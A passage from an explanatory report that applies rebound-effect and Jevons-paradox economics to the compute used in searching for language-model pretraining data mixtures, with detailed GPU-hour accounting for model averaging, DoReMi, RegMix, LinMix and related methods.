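where supply elasticity is the percentage by which producers expand supply when the price rises by 1%. Gillingham and colleagues report a loss of about 30% for oil with a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1. It reaches 76% if demand is more elastic, at 0.6, and supply less so, at 0.2. They point out that this channel alone cannot cause backfire, because other buyers use more only if the price has fallen, and the price stays down only if total demand is lower. If manufacturers could make no extra chips at all, the loss would be 100%, as on the full cluster.

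A single laboratory's mixture search is too small to affect chip rental prices. If the whole industry adopted a cheaper method, the effect might be noticeable, but it would still be limited because mixture search is a small share of all computing.

Economy-wide backfire has to come from growth. An efficiency gain can draw investment into energy-intensive industries, lead to inventions elsewhere or bring idle resources into use. Jevons relied on such effects in his account of coal. Gillingham and colleagues consider them the least well measured part of rebound.

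### The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Len Brookes revived Jevons's argument. Saunders (1992) named it after them and expressed it mathematically in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*. The postulate is that, if the real price of energy stays fixed, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would have been without those gains.

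Saunders used a standard model of economic growth in which an economy makes a single product from capital, labour and energy. He ran it to 2100 with efficiency improving by 1.2% a year, either for one input or for all three (described in Sorrell and Dimitropoulos, 2007, *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*).

The results depended on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another without changing output. In the common Cobb–Douglas version of the model, this elasticity is always 1, and every kind of efficiency gain raised energy use. In a more flexible version, better energy efficiency raised energy use only if energy could easily replace the other inputs. More productive capital or labour raised energy use in both versions. A better data mixture is similar to more productive capital or labour because it makes an input other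 than compute more productive, which can increase compute use.

Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, gives a formula for short-run rebound in the flexible version:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{1 - S}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs, and *S* is energy's share of total costs. If σ is 0.7 and energy makes up 10% of costs, rebound is 78%. Stern calculates about 83% for the long run, when capital can grow too. Backfire begins at a σ of 0.9. Some research Stern cites puts σ between 0.6 and 1, which would mean a short-run rebound of 67% to 111%.

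For AI research, the corresponding question is how easily compute can replace researchers' work. If it can't do so easily, people become the bottleneck as experiments need less compute, and the saved compute has fewer uses. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking and compute probably replace each other more easily in AI research than economic estimates for other fields suggest. By Saunders's reasoning, easier substitution would mean more rebound, but the degree of substitution is disputed.

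Richard Howarth objected in 1997 that Saunders had ignored the other costs of using energy. An engine needs capital and labour as well as fuel, so fuel is only part of the cost of running it, and the engine's work is only part of the cost of a product. Both shares are usually small, so Howarth concluded that backfire was unlikely. The same reasoning applies to compute as a share of an experiment's cost, and to the search for a data mixture as a share of a project's cost. Saunders replied that Howarth had assumed inputs in fixed proportions. When Saunders used a Cobb–Douglas function instead, he found backfire again.

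The arguments on both sides are weakened because the choice of formula can determine the answer in advance. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos show that some common formulas always produce energy savings and others never do. Gillingham and colleagues make the same criticism of Saunders's original model. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos found no adequate evidence that all cost-effective efficiency gains cause backfire, but thought the arguments for it deserved more attention. They add that a small cost share may be misleading, because new technology often saves labour and capital along with energy, and so lowers costs by much more than the energy bill.

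### What energy studies have found

Most estimates of energy rebound are below 100%. For driving and household electricity, mainly in rich countries, Gillingham and colleagues find direct rebound of 5 to 40%, with most studies between 5 and 25%. Rebound is about 20 to 40% when it also includes the energy used by other things households buy with their savings. They do not expect economy-wide rebound to exceed 60% in most cases, but they call this a subjective assessment.

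Later reviews give higher figures. Brockway and colleagues collected 21 studies that used computer models of whole economies and found an average rebound of 58%, with a median of 55%. Twelve studies using other methods averaged 71%, and three of them found more than 100%. Stern puts most model-based estimates between 50 and 100%. He gives weight to two recent studies of the United States that found about 100%, though he says it is easy to question whether either isolated an improvement in energy efficiency.

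Rebound estimates vary widely around these averages, from about 12% to over 200% when researchers varied the assumptions in the models that Brockway and colleagues reviewed. The estimates also depend on where the boundary is drawn. A 5% efficiency gain across all production sectors led to a rebound of more than 130% in a model of Scotland, but only about 30% in a model of the United Kingdom. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Scotland's large electricity exports to England and Wales. An AI laboratory is more like Scotland because it can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so its own compute use may rise much more than the industry's.

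The figures for household driving are a poor guide to mixture experiments, because people want to spend only a limited amount of time in their cars. Industrial producers are a better comparison, and Brockway and colleagues find that rebound tends to be larger in energy-intensive industries. But these studies mostly simulate efficiency gains of 1 to 10%, and none measures demand for experiments. They make substantial rebound plausible, but they don't show that backfire is likely.

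### What would count as evidence of backfire

Backfire occurs when an efficiency gain makes total use higher than it would have been without the gain, so growth in total use alone does not show backfire. Gillingham and colleagues describe the ideal experiment as comparing two worlds, one with the improvement and one without it.

Wiesner and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2018 the computation done in data centres grew by 550%, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%. Whether efficiency reduced electricity use depends on how much computation would have grown without better equipment. If it would have grown just as fast, electricity use would have risen to 6.5 times its 2010 level, and efficiency prevented most of that rise. If it would have grown by less than about 6%, efficiency slightly increased electricity use. Such a backfire is hard to believe, but the totals alone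 cannot rule it out.

The opposite mistake is to calculate savings as if the laboratory would have run just as many experiments without the efficiency gain. The laboratory that now runs 400 proxy models at one GPU hour each might claim to have saved 3,600 GPU hours, because 400 models would once have taken 4,000. But when each model took 10 GPU hours, it would have run only 100, using 1,000 GPU hours in total, so the true saving is 600. Brookes made this objection to official estimates of energy savings, which assumed that the economy would have grown just as much without the efficiency gains.

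Efficiency gains also tend to come with other changes. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7% after households replaced a refrigerator, and it rose after they replaced an air conditioner. The new machines may have been larger or quieter, so these results do not isolate the rebound effect. A new mixture method may likewise predict better and use less compute, and developers may run more experiments for either reason.

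A large company could estimate how a cheaper method affects total compute use by giving it to half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing the GPU hours that each half used over the following year, including final training runs. The teams would need separate compute budgets, because on a shared cluster the other half would use some of the hours that the method freed, and the method would appear to save more than it did. If the cluster was always full, the company would also have to compare how many new chips each half requested.

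## A controlled study: testing mixtures by averaging separately trained models

The worry that more efficient mixture experiments could raise total compute use dates back to a paper that Na and colleagues presented in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The paper introduces a way to test a data mixture without training a model on it, and compares this method with ordinary training on the same mixtures. It reports token counts and GPU hours, so readers can work out how much compute the method saves and what would use up the saving.

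### How averaging replaces training

Na and colleagues start with a single model that has trained on general text. They divide the data they want to study into slices of similar size and train a separate copy of the starting model on each slice. To test a mixture of several slices, they average the parameters of the corresponding models, position by position. For *k* slices, the parameters of the new model are

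$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

where θᵢ stands for the parameters of the model trained on slice *i*. The average is itself a working language model. Its score on test text serves as an estimate of the score that a model would get after training directly on all *k* slices.

Averaging takes almost no computation, and a developer can reuse each slice model in any number of mixtures, so a new slice adds only one training run. If the developer instead trained a model on every pair of slices, the amount of training would grow with the square of the number of slices, or with the cube if they trained one on every triple. Averaging requires storing all the slice models, but 128 models with 130 million parameters each fit into about 33 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

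The copies need a shared starting point. Models trained separately from scratch can store similar abilities in different parameters, and averaging then blends unrelated numbers. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (*Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, 2025) averaged the parameters of 280-million-parameter models that had no shared start. The averaged models' scores had a rank correlation of −0.139 with the scores of models actually trained on the mixtures, so they were useless for choosing a mixture. Combining the models' predictions instead of their parameters gave a correlation of 0.951.

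### How well the averages predicted real training

Na and colleagues sorted 43.9 billion tokens of research papers into 128 slices by field and year. The median slice had 287 million tokens. Of the 22 fields, physics had 20 slices, biology had 18 and philosophy had one. They added 11 slices of Wikipedia, one for each broad topic.

The starting model trained on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia articles, and each copy then trained on one billion tokens from its slice. Most models had 130 million parameters, though some experiments used models with 1.1 billion. The test text came from nine collections, including news, web pages and forum posts. The score was perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better.

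For each mixture in the table, Na and colleagues also trained a model directly and compared its perplexity with that of the average.

| Mixtures | Number tested | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of research-paper slices | 50 | 0.961 |
| Triples of research-paper slices | 50 | 0.951 |
| Pairs of Wikipedia topics | 20 | 0.993 |
| Pairs of research fields | 14 | 0.984 |
| A research field with a Wikipedia topic | 15 | 0.989 |
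| Pairs of research fields, small averages against 1.1-billion-parameter models | 14 | 0.926 |

The figures for whole fields depend on how the slices are weighted. In a mixture of physics and philosophy, a plain average of all 21 slice models gives philosophy less than 5% of the weight. Na and colleagues also tried averaging within each field and then averaging the two results, which gives philosophy half. For pairs of research fields, this two-step average reached 0.984 and the plain average 0.848. When a research field was paired with a Wikipedia topic, the plain average did better, at 0.989 compared with 0.807. Na and colleagues attribute this to the greater imbalance in size between research fields and Wikipedia topics. That may be right, but a developer with unfamiliar data might have to train some models directly to find out which average to use.

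The last row matters most in practice because its averages serve as proxies for a larger model. The averages predicted the larger models slightly better, with a correlation of 0.926, than small models trained directly on the same 14 pairs, which had a correlation of 0.907. The difference means little with only 14 pairs, because a rough 95% interval around 0.926 runs from 0.78 to 0.98, but there is no sign that averaging made the small models worse predictors.

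Na and colleagues also looked for the research field that would best complement Wikipedia's technology articles. Across the nine test collections, the field that averaging ranked first out of 22 had a median true rank of second and was never lower than fifth. The correlations were weaker for pairs drawn from the six smallest fields, most of them in the humanities. Na and colleagues suspect this is because these fields are too alike.

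The study tests only which slices to include, not how much of each, and it compares only mixtures with the same number of parts. *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *MergeMix* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) have since extended averaging to unequal proportions and larger models. Na and colleagues also measured only perplexity, and a model with low perplexity is not necessarily good at mathematics or programming.

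The study didn't establish how long the copies can train separately before their average stops being informative. None of its models trained for more than 27 billion tokens after the shared 42 billion. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), longer fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of separate language models from 78.2% to 81.9%, but every merging method tested then gave worse results. If the same happens in pretraining, developers can't simply use more compute on each slice to get better predictions.

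### Counting the GPU hours

Training one small slice model took about five hours on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. The 14 pairs of research fields drew on 19 fields and 104 slices, so the slice models took about 520 GPU hours. The models trained directly on the same pairs processed 163 billion tokens, which comes to 815 GPU hours at five hours per billion. Na and colleagues call the 815 hours a lower bound, because the longer runs used several GPUs at once and lost time to communication between them.

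Averaging saved about 36% for these 14 pairs. But the same 104 slice models also covered another 157 pairs of fields with no further training. The three remaining fields added 24 slices and 120 GPU hours, so covering all 231 pairs took 640 GPU hours. By the earlier conversion, that is about 0.4 MWh of electricity if each chip draws 300 watts.

| Mixtures | Number | Direct training (GPU hours) | Averaging (GPU hours) | Ratio |
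|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 pairs of fields | 14 | 815 | 520 | 1.6 |
| All pairs of fields | 231 | 13,440 | 640 | 21 |
| All pairs of slices | 8,128 | 81,280 | 640 | 127 |
| All triples of slices | 341,376 | 5,120,640 | 640 | 8,001 |

The ratio is the average number of mixtures that include each slice, so a developer whose test mixtures shared no slices would save nothing.

Na and colleagues give a different figure for direct training on all 231 pairs of fields: 2,688 GPU hours instead of 13,440. They seem to have mistaken tokens for hours. Each field forms a pair with each of the 21 others, so each of the 128 slices appears in 21 pairs:

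$$21 \times 128 = 2{,}688 \text{ billion tokens}$$

$$2{,}688 \times 5 = 13{,}440 \text{ GPU hours}$$

The 14 pairs support this reading, because they averaged 163 ÷ 14 = 11.6 billion tokens each, and 2,688 ÷ 231 is also 11.6. If 2,688 were GPU hours, the average pair would take 11.6 hours to train, but the 14 that Na and colleagues trained took at least 58 GPU hours each. The error understates the advantage of their own method by making a 21-fold difference look fourfold.

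### What the 640 hours leave out

At five GPU hours per billion tokens, training the shared starting model on 42 billion tokens took about 210 GPU hours. Na and colleagues also started their directly trained models from it, so both methods used those hours in their study. But only averaging requires a shared starting model, so a developer who trains directly could avoid them. If the 210 hours are counted only against averaging, its saving on the 14 pairs shrinks from 295 GPU hours to 85. For all 231 pairs, they make little difference to the saving.

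Evaluating one mixture takes little compute, but each mixture must be evaluated separately. The nine test collections contain about 27 million tokens. Since processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, scoring one averaged model should take about 0.045 GPU hours, or a little under three minutes. Scoring all 231 pairs of fields would then take about 10 GPU hours. All pairs of slices would take 366, and all triples of slices about 15,400, which is 24 times as much as training the slice models. With averaging, training compute no longer grows with the number of combinations, but evaluation compute does, so a developer still can't test every mixture.

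Harder tests take more compute. Li and colleagues measured 0.3 GPU hours for one round of general, coding and mathematics tests on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. At that rate, 231 evaluations would take about 69 GPU hours.

The 640 hours also exclude the direct runs that showed the method works. Na and colleagues estimate that repeating their experiments on the small models would take at least 2,000 GPU hours. Their own figures suggest considerably more:

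| Training | Billions of tokens | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Slice models for research papers and Wikipedia | 139 | 695 |
| Direct runs on pairs and triples of slices | 290 | 1,450 |
| Direct runs on the 14 pairs of fields | 163 | 815 |
| Total | 592 | 2,960 |

This leaves out the starting model and several smaller experiments. Other developers would not need to repeat all of this work, but a careful one would probably train a few mixtures directly before trusting averaged models on new data.

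### Testing the Jevons statement

Na and Strubell, who also worked on the energy measurements described earlier, wrote with their co-authors that the method should lead to more frequent testing of mixtures. They added that, by the Jevons paradox, its efficiency gains "could lead to increased overall resource consumption rather than a reduction". They did not estimate how likely this was. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, raises the broader concern that more efficient training may lead researchers to run more experiments and train for longer.

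The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the rebound from extra testing. Suppose a laboratory would have trained directly on 14 pairs of fields, using 815 GPU hours. Testing the same 14 pairs by averaging would take 520 hours, saving 295. If the laboratory instead used averaging to test all 231 pairs, more than 16 times as many, it would use 640 hours and still save 175. The extra testing would use 120 of the 295 hours saved, a rebound of 41%.

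The earlier formula for backfire doesn't apply here because it assumed that every experiment takes the same amount of compute. Nearly all the compute goes into training the slice models, after which each additional mixture requires only an evaluation. At 0.045 GPU hours per evaluation, the laboratory would have to test about 3,900 mixtures before it used more than 815 GPU hours. Testing more combinations of the same slices is therefore unlikely to cause backfire.

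Total use rises much more easily if the laboratory changes what it trains. The next table compares several possible responses with the original 815 GPU hours, excluding evaluation and the starting model.

| Response | GPU hours | Compared with 815 |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 231 pairs, as above | 640 | 0.8 times |
| Also train the 14 pairs directly as a check | 1,455 | 1.8 times |
| Use slice models with 1.1 billion parameters | 1,900 to 5,400 | 2.3 to 6.6 times |
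| Cut the data into 1,280 slices, with a billion tokens of training on each | 6,400 | 7.9 times |
| Cut the data into 1,280 slices, with 100 million tokens of training on each | 640 | 0.8 times |

The estimate for the larger models is a range because training the small ones used little of the chips' capacity, and training larger ones might use more. By the six-operations rule, the small models' training averaged about 43 trillion operations per second, or 14% of an A100's peak of 312 trillion. The upper figure assumes the same utilisation for the larger models, and the lower one assumes 40%. At 14%, training would exceed 815 GPU hours once the slice models reached only about 165 million parameters.

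Finer slices raise the total only if each one gets as much training as before. Li and colleagues kept that amount constant when they went from 7 parts to 15, and the training budget grew from about 210 billion tokens to 450 billion. Adding new data has a similar effect, since each additional slice takes another five hours, and 35 new slices would use up the rest of the saving. Changing the starting model would be more disruptive, because the old slice models could no longer be averaged with new ones and the laboratory would have to train all 128 again.

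These responses count as backfire only if averaging caused them. A laboratory that moves to larger proxy models might have done so anyway, and training directly on the 14 pairs at the larger size would have taken even more compute than averaging. Na and colleagues chose 14 pairs to check their predictions, so we can infer little from that number about what a developer would have tested without averaging.

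### Savings against runs nobody would have made

The largest number in the study is the 5,120,640 GPU hours that direct training on every triple of slices would take. This is the correct product of 341,376 triples, three billion tokens per triple and five GPU hours per billion tokens. It equals about 585 years on a single GPU, and is nearly twice the GPU hours that DeepSeek reported using to train DeepSeek-V3 in full, although DeepSeek's chips were faster. Nobody would use that much compute to decide which research papers to train a 130-million-parameter model on.

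Na and colleagues offer the figure as a comparison between methods, not as a measure of electricity saved. Subtracting 640 from it gives five million GPU hours, which would overstate the saving. Their own direct training runs, on 50 triples and 50 pairs of slices from the same papers, are a more realistic guide to what a developer would have done without averaging. The triples took 750 GPU hours and the pairs took 500.

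| Alternative to training all 128 slice models | GPU hours | Change in compute from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training on every triple | 5,120,640 | 99.99% less |
| Direct training on 50 triples | 750 | 15% less |
| Direct training on 50 pairs | 500 | 28% more |

If a developer needs all 128 slice models, averaging saves training compute only when the alternative is direct training on at least 43 triples or 65 pairs. For fewer mixtures, averaging uses more compute than direct training, but the developer learns more because it can also use the slice models to score mixtures that it would never have had enough compute to train on directly. That information may well be worth the extra compute, but averaging doesn't save energy in this case.

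In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) propose a "reinvestment" test for efficiency claims in AI, based on what the savings made possible. They argue that a report of lower energy per task fails the test if it omits what happened to the energy saved. To pass, a mixing method would need records from the developers who adopted it, showing how many models they trained before and after, how large those models were, and which projects received the freed GPU hours.

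## Compute statements in other data-mixing papers

Averaging separately trained models is one way to choose a data mixture with less compute. Other methods adjust the weights during a single small run, fit a formula to the results of a swarm of training runs, choose more informative mixtures to test, or reuse old results. Their developers often report how much compute the search took, and a few also report the compute used to train larger models on the chosen mixture.

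### One or two small runs

DoReMi (2023) needs only two small models. The first trains on an ordinary mixture. While the second trains, DoReMi compares the two models' errors in each domain and gives more weight to the domains where the second is furthest behind the first. DoGE (2024) trains one small model and adjusts the weights by computing a separate gradient for each domain, the direction in which that domain's text would move the model's parameters.

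*CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) calculates domain weights from a small model's internal representations instead of adjusting them during training. The team trains the model briefly on equal shares of every domain, runs 4,000 samples from each domain through it, and averages the representations into one vector per domain. Domains whose vectors resemble a combination of the others get more weight, because their material is widely useful. The table compares the compute used for each search with the 56 H100 hours the team needed to train a 684-million-parameter base model.

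| Method | GPU hours for the search | Added to the base model's cost | Reported operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 7.4 | 13% | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ |
| DoGE | 6.3 | 11% | 6.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Chameleon | 0.8 | 1.4% | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

Replacing DoReMi with Chameleon would cut the combined total by 10%, from 63.4 hours to 56.8. However, the base model is small, and the search takes the same number of hours whatever the base model's size. If the base model took 5,600 hours to train, DoReMi would add only 0.13%.

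DoGE uses half as many operations as DoReMi but takes 85% as many hours. Computing a gradient for each domain makes every training step take about 1.7 times as long with seven domains and about 2.5 times as long with 17. The operation count seems to leave out this extra work.

Xie and colleagues call the figures for DoReMi and DoGE a lower bound because both methods need a lot of tuning. In their test, DoReMi's weight for scientific papers fell from 25% after 1,000 steps to 6% after 10,000, so the result depends on when the developer stops. Eight DoReMi runs would take longer than training the base model. Chameleon's weights changed much less when the team varied the length of training and the size of the small model, though Chameleon has its own setting for how unequal the weights are.

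Chameleon also saves compute when the data change. When the team moved from a dataset with seven domains to one with 17, they reused the same small model and needed 1/290 of the operations of a new DoReMi search.

### Fitting a formula to a swarm

RegMix, from 2024, trained each of its 512 proxy models on one billion tokens. Its developers fitted a regression to the results, used it to score a large pool of random mixtures, and averaged the ones with the best scores. *Data Mixing Laws*, from the same year, assumes a particular formula for the error:

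$$\hat{f}(p) = c + \exp(a_1p_1 + \dots + a_np_n)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of domain *i*, and the developer estimates *c* and the *a* values from the proxy runs. With *n* domains, this takes at least *n* + 1 runs. The developer also fits curves across model sizes and training lengths to predict how a mixture would perform in a model larger than any tested.

Published compute figures for both methods are uncertain. RegMix describes its proxy models as having one million parameters, not counting the embeddings, which store a vector for each item in the vocabulary. Chen, Murray and colleagues examined the public code and found that the models had closer to 15 million parameters. By the six-operations rule, the 512 runs would have taken 3.1 × 10¹⁸ operations with one million parameters and 4.6 × 10¹⁹ with 15 million.

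The same uncertainty affects Xie and colleagues' comparison, in which RegMix needs slightly fewer operations than DoReMi. They give 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for a RegMix search with 200 proxies, which is what the rule gives if each proxy has one million parameters and trains on a billion tokens. If their proxies also had closer to 15 million parameters, RegMix needed about 13 times as many operations as DoReMi.

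They give 5.36 × 10¹⁹ operations for *Data Mixing Laws*, counting 20 mixtures at each of four model sizes from 70 to 410 million parameters. That total implies fewer than 500 million tokens per run, which looks low for models of this size, and the true total may be much higher.

### Choosing more informative runs

Most developers draw their test mixtures at random. Mao and Du instead chose mixtures to make the fitted formula's predictions as precise as possible. In their designs, a typical proxy model trains on a single domain or on two in equal parts.

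In a simulation, they matched RegMix's ranking accuracy after removing about a quarter of its 512 runs. But they generated the simulated results from the same kind of formula that the design assumes, plus random noise, and real training results may be less regular. They trained no new models, so the one-quarter reduction is a prediction about future searches, not a measured result.

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) applies a similar idea to real training. It sets a maximum share for each domain so that the large model will not have to repeat any text. In each proxy run, nearly every domain gets either its maximum share or nothing. Researchers can then estimate each domain's contribution with a simple linear formula.

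The method made little difference with 24 domains but a large one with 288. With 288, nearly all random mixtures within the limits were close to the natural proportions, and the scores of the models trained on them varied too little to fit a formula well. A formula fitted to 512 models, half of the LinMix swarm, predicted better than one fitted to 1,024 models trained on random mixtures. Each proxy took 0.7 GPU hours, so the smaller swarm saved about 360 GPU hours.

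*ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) chooses its runs one at a time. A statistical model estimates how well each untested mixture would perform and how uncertain that estimate is. The software then selects the mixture and model size expected to give the most information for the compute used, and updates its estimates after the run. It uses small models almost entirely at first and larger ones later.

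On RegMix's published results, this procedure found the best mixture with 7.73 units of compute. It needed 24 units when limited to full-sized models, and the best rival method needed 45. The team did not know how long RegMix's runs had taken, so they assumed that compute was proportional to model size. In the paper's other comparisons, the method's advantage ranged from 1.9-fold to 19-fold, depending on the data and the proxy size.

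These are also replays. When the software chose a run, the team looked up the result of one already completed. To get these results for fine-tuning (later training on example instructions and answers), the team trained 460 models with 0.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters. This took 13,119 hours on A100 chips, or about 29 hours per model. They published the results, so other researchers can compare search methods without training any models.

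### Reusing old weights and old models

Chen, Murray and colleagues reduce the compute needed to update a mixture after the domains change. Their method keeps the old domains in the same proportions to one another and treats them as a single domain. For example, a developer who adds a fourth domain to a mixture of 25%, 25% and 50% has to find only two shares, one for the old group and one for the new domain. If these are 40% and 60%, the full mixture is 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

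This works less well when old and new domains affect the same skills. New code data, for example, may change how much web text about software development the model needs. The team therefore also tested partial reuse, which recalculates some of the old shares, and compared the options over five changes that took the data from 24 domains to 64.

| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement over natural proportions |
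|---|---|---|
| Recalculate everything, with the recommended swarm size | 832 | 12.2% |
| Recalculate everything, with about a third as many runs | 216 to 272 | 10.8% |
| Recalculate everything, but include old proxy runs | 268 | 11.4% |
| Reuse all unaffected proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse some of them | 272 | 12.0% |

Full reuse needed 74% fewer runs than the first option, and partial reuse needed 67% fewer. A developer could have cut about as many runs by training smaller swarms, but the mixture would have been somewhat worse. The main benefit of reuse is therefore that developers lose less quality when they cut the number of runs.

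Each proxy model had 30 million parameters and trained on three billion tokens. At the speed that Baniecki and colleagues report for a model of that size, the 832 runs would take about 500 GPU hours, and partial reuse would take about 160.

Na and colleagues tested merging, which reuses trained models instead of mixture weights. Li and colleagues trained seven 1.7-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each and merged them in 112 proportions. To rank mixtures equally well with directly trained proxies, they needed 112 models trained on 12 billion tokens each. Their reported rate of 23 H800 GPU hours per billion tokens gives the following compute totals.

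| Training | Billions of tokens | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Merging search | 212 | 4,900 |
| Equally accurate search with trained proxies | 1,344 | 30,900 |
| 96 reference models used to check the rankings | 4,800 | 110,400 |
| One model trained on the chosen mixture | 50 | 1,150 |

Merging cut the search's compute by a factor of more than six, but the search still took over four times as much compute as training one model on the resulting mixture. Checking the method took about 23 times as much compute as the search. Other developers don't have to repeat that check, but it would still take five searches to save as much energy as the check used, and that assumes each developer would otherwise have trained all 112 proxies.

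### The full account of one project

*LinMix* has an unusually complete compute statement. Baniecki and colleagues list the hours for each type of model and estimate the project's total, including work not reported in the results.

| Item | GPU hours | Share of project |
|---|---|---|
| 7,168 proxy models | 6,600 | 13% |
| 44 target models | 25,100 | 49% |
| Evaluation | about 2,300 | 5% |
| Preliminary work and failed jobs | about 17,000 | 33% |
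| Whole project | 51,000 | 100% |

If the proxy models had needed a tenth of the compute, the project would have used about 12% less compute overall. Reducing proxy compute can't save much here because the 44 target models used almost four times as many hours as the more than 7,000 proxies.

The 13% may be too low, because some of the preliminary work and failed jobs probably involved proxies too. If proxies took the same share of those 17,000 hours as of the reported experiments, they used 19% of the total. The upper limit is 46%, if all 17,000 hours went to proxies.

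Much of the proxy compute also went to testing the method. The team trained swarms for two sampling methods to compare them, which roughly doubled the hours. About 2,200 of the 6,600 hours went to extra swarms used to test whether results from one proxy size carried over to another.

At the H100 power and overhead figures used earlier, 51,000 GPU hours would use about 64 MWh of electricity. The team used GH200 chips, which combine a GPU with a CPU, so the true figure could differ.

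### One target model instead of 44

A developer who wants one good model may train one swarm and then one target model, rather than 44 target models to compare methods. The search then takes a larger share of the total. The next table uses Baniecki and colleagues' hours per run and leaves out evaluation.

| Search | Target model | Swarm (GPU hours) | Target (GPU hours) | Swarm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
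| 24 domains, 512 proxies of 30 million parameters | 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 102 | 233 | 30% |
| 288 domains, 1,024 proxies of 60 million | 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 717 | 233 | 75% |
| 40 domains, 512 proxies of 100 million | 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 1,331 | 1,700 | 44% |
| 512 proxies of 30 million | 4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 102 | 2,500 | 4% |

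The last row is Baniecki and colleagues' own example of how little compute a search needs. For their actual four-billion-parameter models, they used larger proxies because they expected 30 million parameters to be too few for learning mathematics and programming. The search with those larger proxies used more than three-quarters as much compute as the target run.

If proxies took a tenth of the compute, this developer's total would fall from about 3,030 GPU hours to 1,830, a saving of 40%. It could then run ten swarms instead of one within the original total. One swarm can also serve several targets. Baniecki and colleagues used the same results to choose separate mixtures for everyday reasoning, programming and mathematics.

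If the target run grew to one million GPU hours and the search did not grow, the 1,331-hour swarm's share of the total would fall to 0.13%. But developers of large models may not rely on such small proxies. Li and colleagues describe a common alternative, training a few models of around eight billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens each. By the six-operations rule, one such run takes about 3,400 H100 hours at 40% utilisation, more than twice as many as the whole swarm.

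Very small proxies also save a little less GPU time than their size suggests. Baniecki and colleagues' one-billion-parameter target run took about 1,200 times as many GPU hours as a 30-million-parameter proxy, while the rule predicts about 1,500 times. Morrison, Na and colleagues measured a much larger shortfall for their 20-million-parameter model.

### When a proxy picks the wrong mixture

A search that uses little compute can still lead to high total compute if it results in a bad target model that the developer has to train again. The evidence on how small a proxy can be seems to conflict at first. Mao and Du fitted a formula to RegMix's results for models said to have one million parameters, and used it to rank 64 mixtures at one billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.975, although Chen, Murray and colleagues had found proxies that small unreliable.

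The conflict mostly disappears if RegMix's proxies really had about 15 million parameters, a size that Chen, Murray and colleagues also found reliable. The two tests also differ, because Chen, Murray and colleagues compared individual proxy models with target models, while Mao and Du's formula combined 512 runs, which averages out some of the noise.

High correlations across random mixtures can also be misleading, because good mixtures are easy to tell from terrible ones, and developers need to choose among the good ones. In Li and colleagues' test, the merged models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with those of the 96 reference models, but only 0.59 among the best quarter. On general language tests, there was no correlation within that quarter. The most heavily trained proxies did no better there, so merging was not the cause. If the best mixtures perform almost equally on those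 tests, though, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

Some wrong choices do matter. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, DoReMi's mixture gave a lower average perplexity than equal shares at 684 million parameters but a higher one at 1.2 billion. Baniecki and colleagues used RegMix to choose a mixture for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The resulting four-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of them, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on the natural proportions and 33.7% for one trained on LinMix's mixture. RegMix and LinMix both used 100-million-parameter proxies, so the difference between their scores came from the mixtures they tested and the formulas they fitted, or from chance, since the team trained each target model only once.

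The reliability of proxies matters more when the target run is larger. Suppose smaller proxies save *s* GPU hours and the target run takes *T* GPU hours. If a wrong choice always means one full rerun, the smaller proxies save compute on average only if they raise the chance of a wrong choice by less than *s*/*T*.

Replacing the 100-million-parameter proxies with 30-million-parameter ones would save about 1,230 hours for the four-billion-parameter target. The saving is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a rerun by more than 72 percentage points. For a target that takes a million hours, the limit is 0.12 percentage points. Developers of very large models therefore have more reason than a small laboratory to use extra compute on proxies. However, they may accept a slightly worse model rather than retrain, which would weaken this argument.

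### Savings in the final run

The sixfold saving from merging and the savings that Chen, Ouyang and colleagues report apply only to the search, while the threefold saving that Chen, Murray and colleagues report applies to the final run.

At Baniecki and colleagues' training speed, a one-billion-parameter model would take about 730 GPU hours to train on the full 100 billion tokens. Stopping after a third of the steps would save about 490 hours, more than the roughly 340 that partial reuse saved on the search. The gap would widen with a larger target model.

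However, the 490-hour saving comes from choosing a mixture carefully instead of accepting the natural proportions, not from using less compute for the search. Recalculating everything with 832 proxies gave a slightly better mixture than reuse did. A developer who already searched thoroughly would save compute on the search by switching to reuse, but not on the final run. Only a developer who had skipped the old search because it took too much compute would gain the larger saving, and only by stopping the final run early.

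LinMix reduced the compute needed for the search and also improved its result. Its four-billion-parameter model solved 44.4% of a set of short programming tasks, compared with 30.4% for a model trained on natural proportions. Baniecki and colleagues trained both models for the same length of time, so the final run used no less energy.

### Use after publication

None of these papers records how many experiments people ran after adopting the methods, so their figures do not show whether total use fell.

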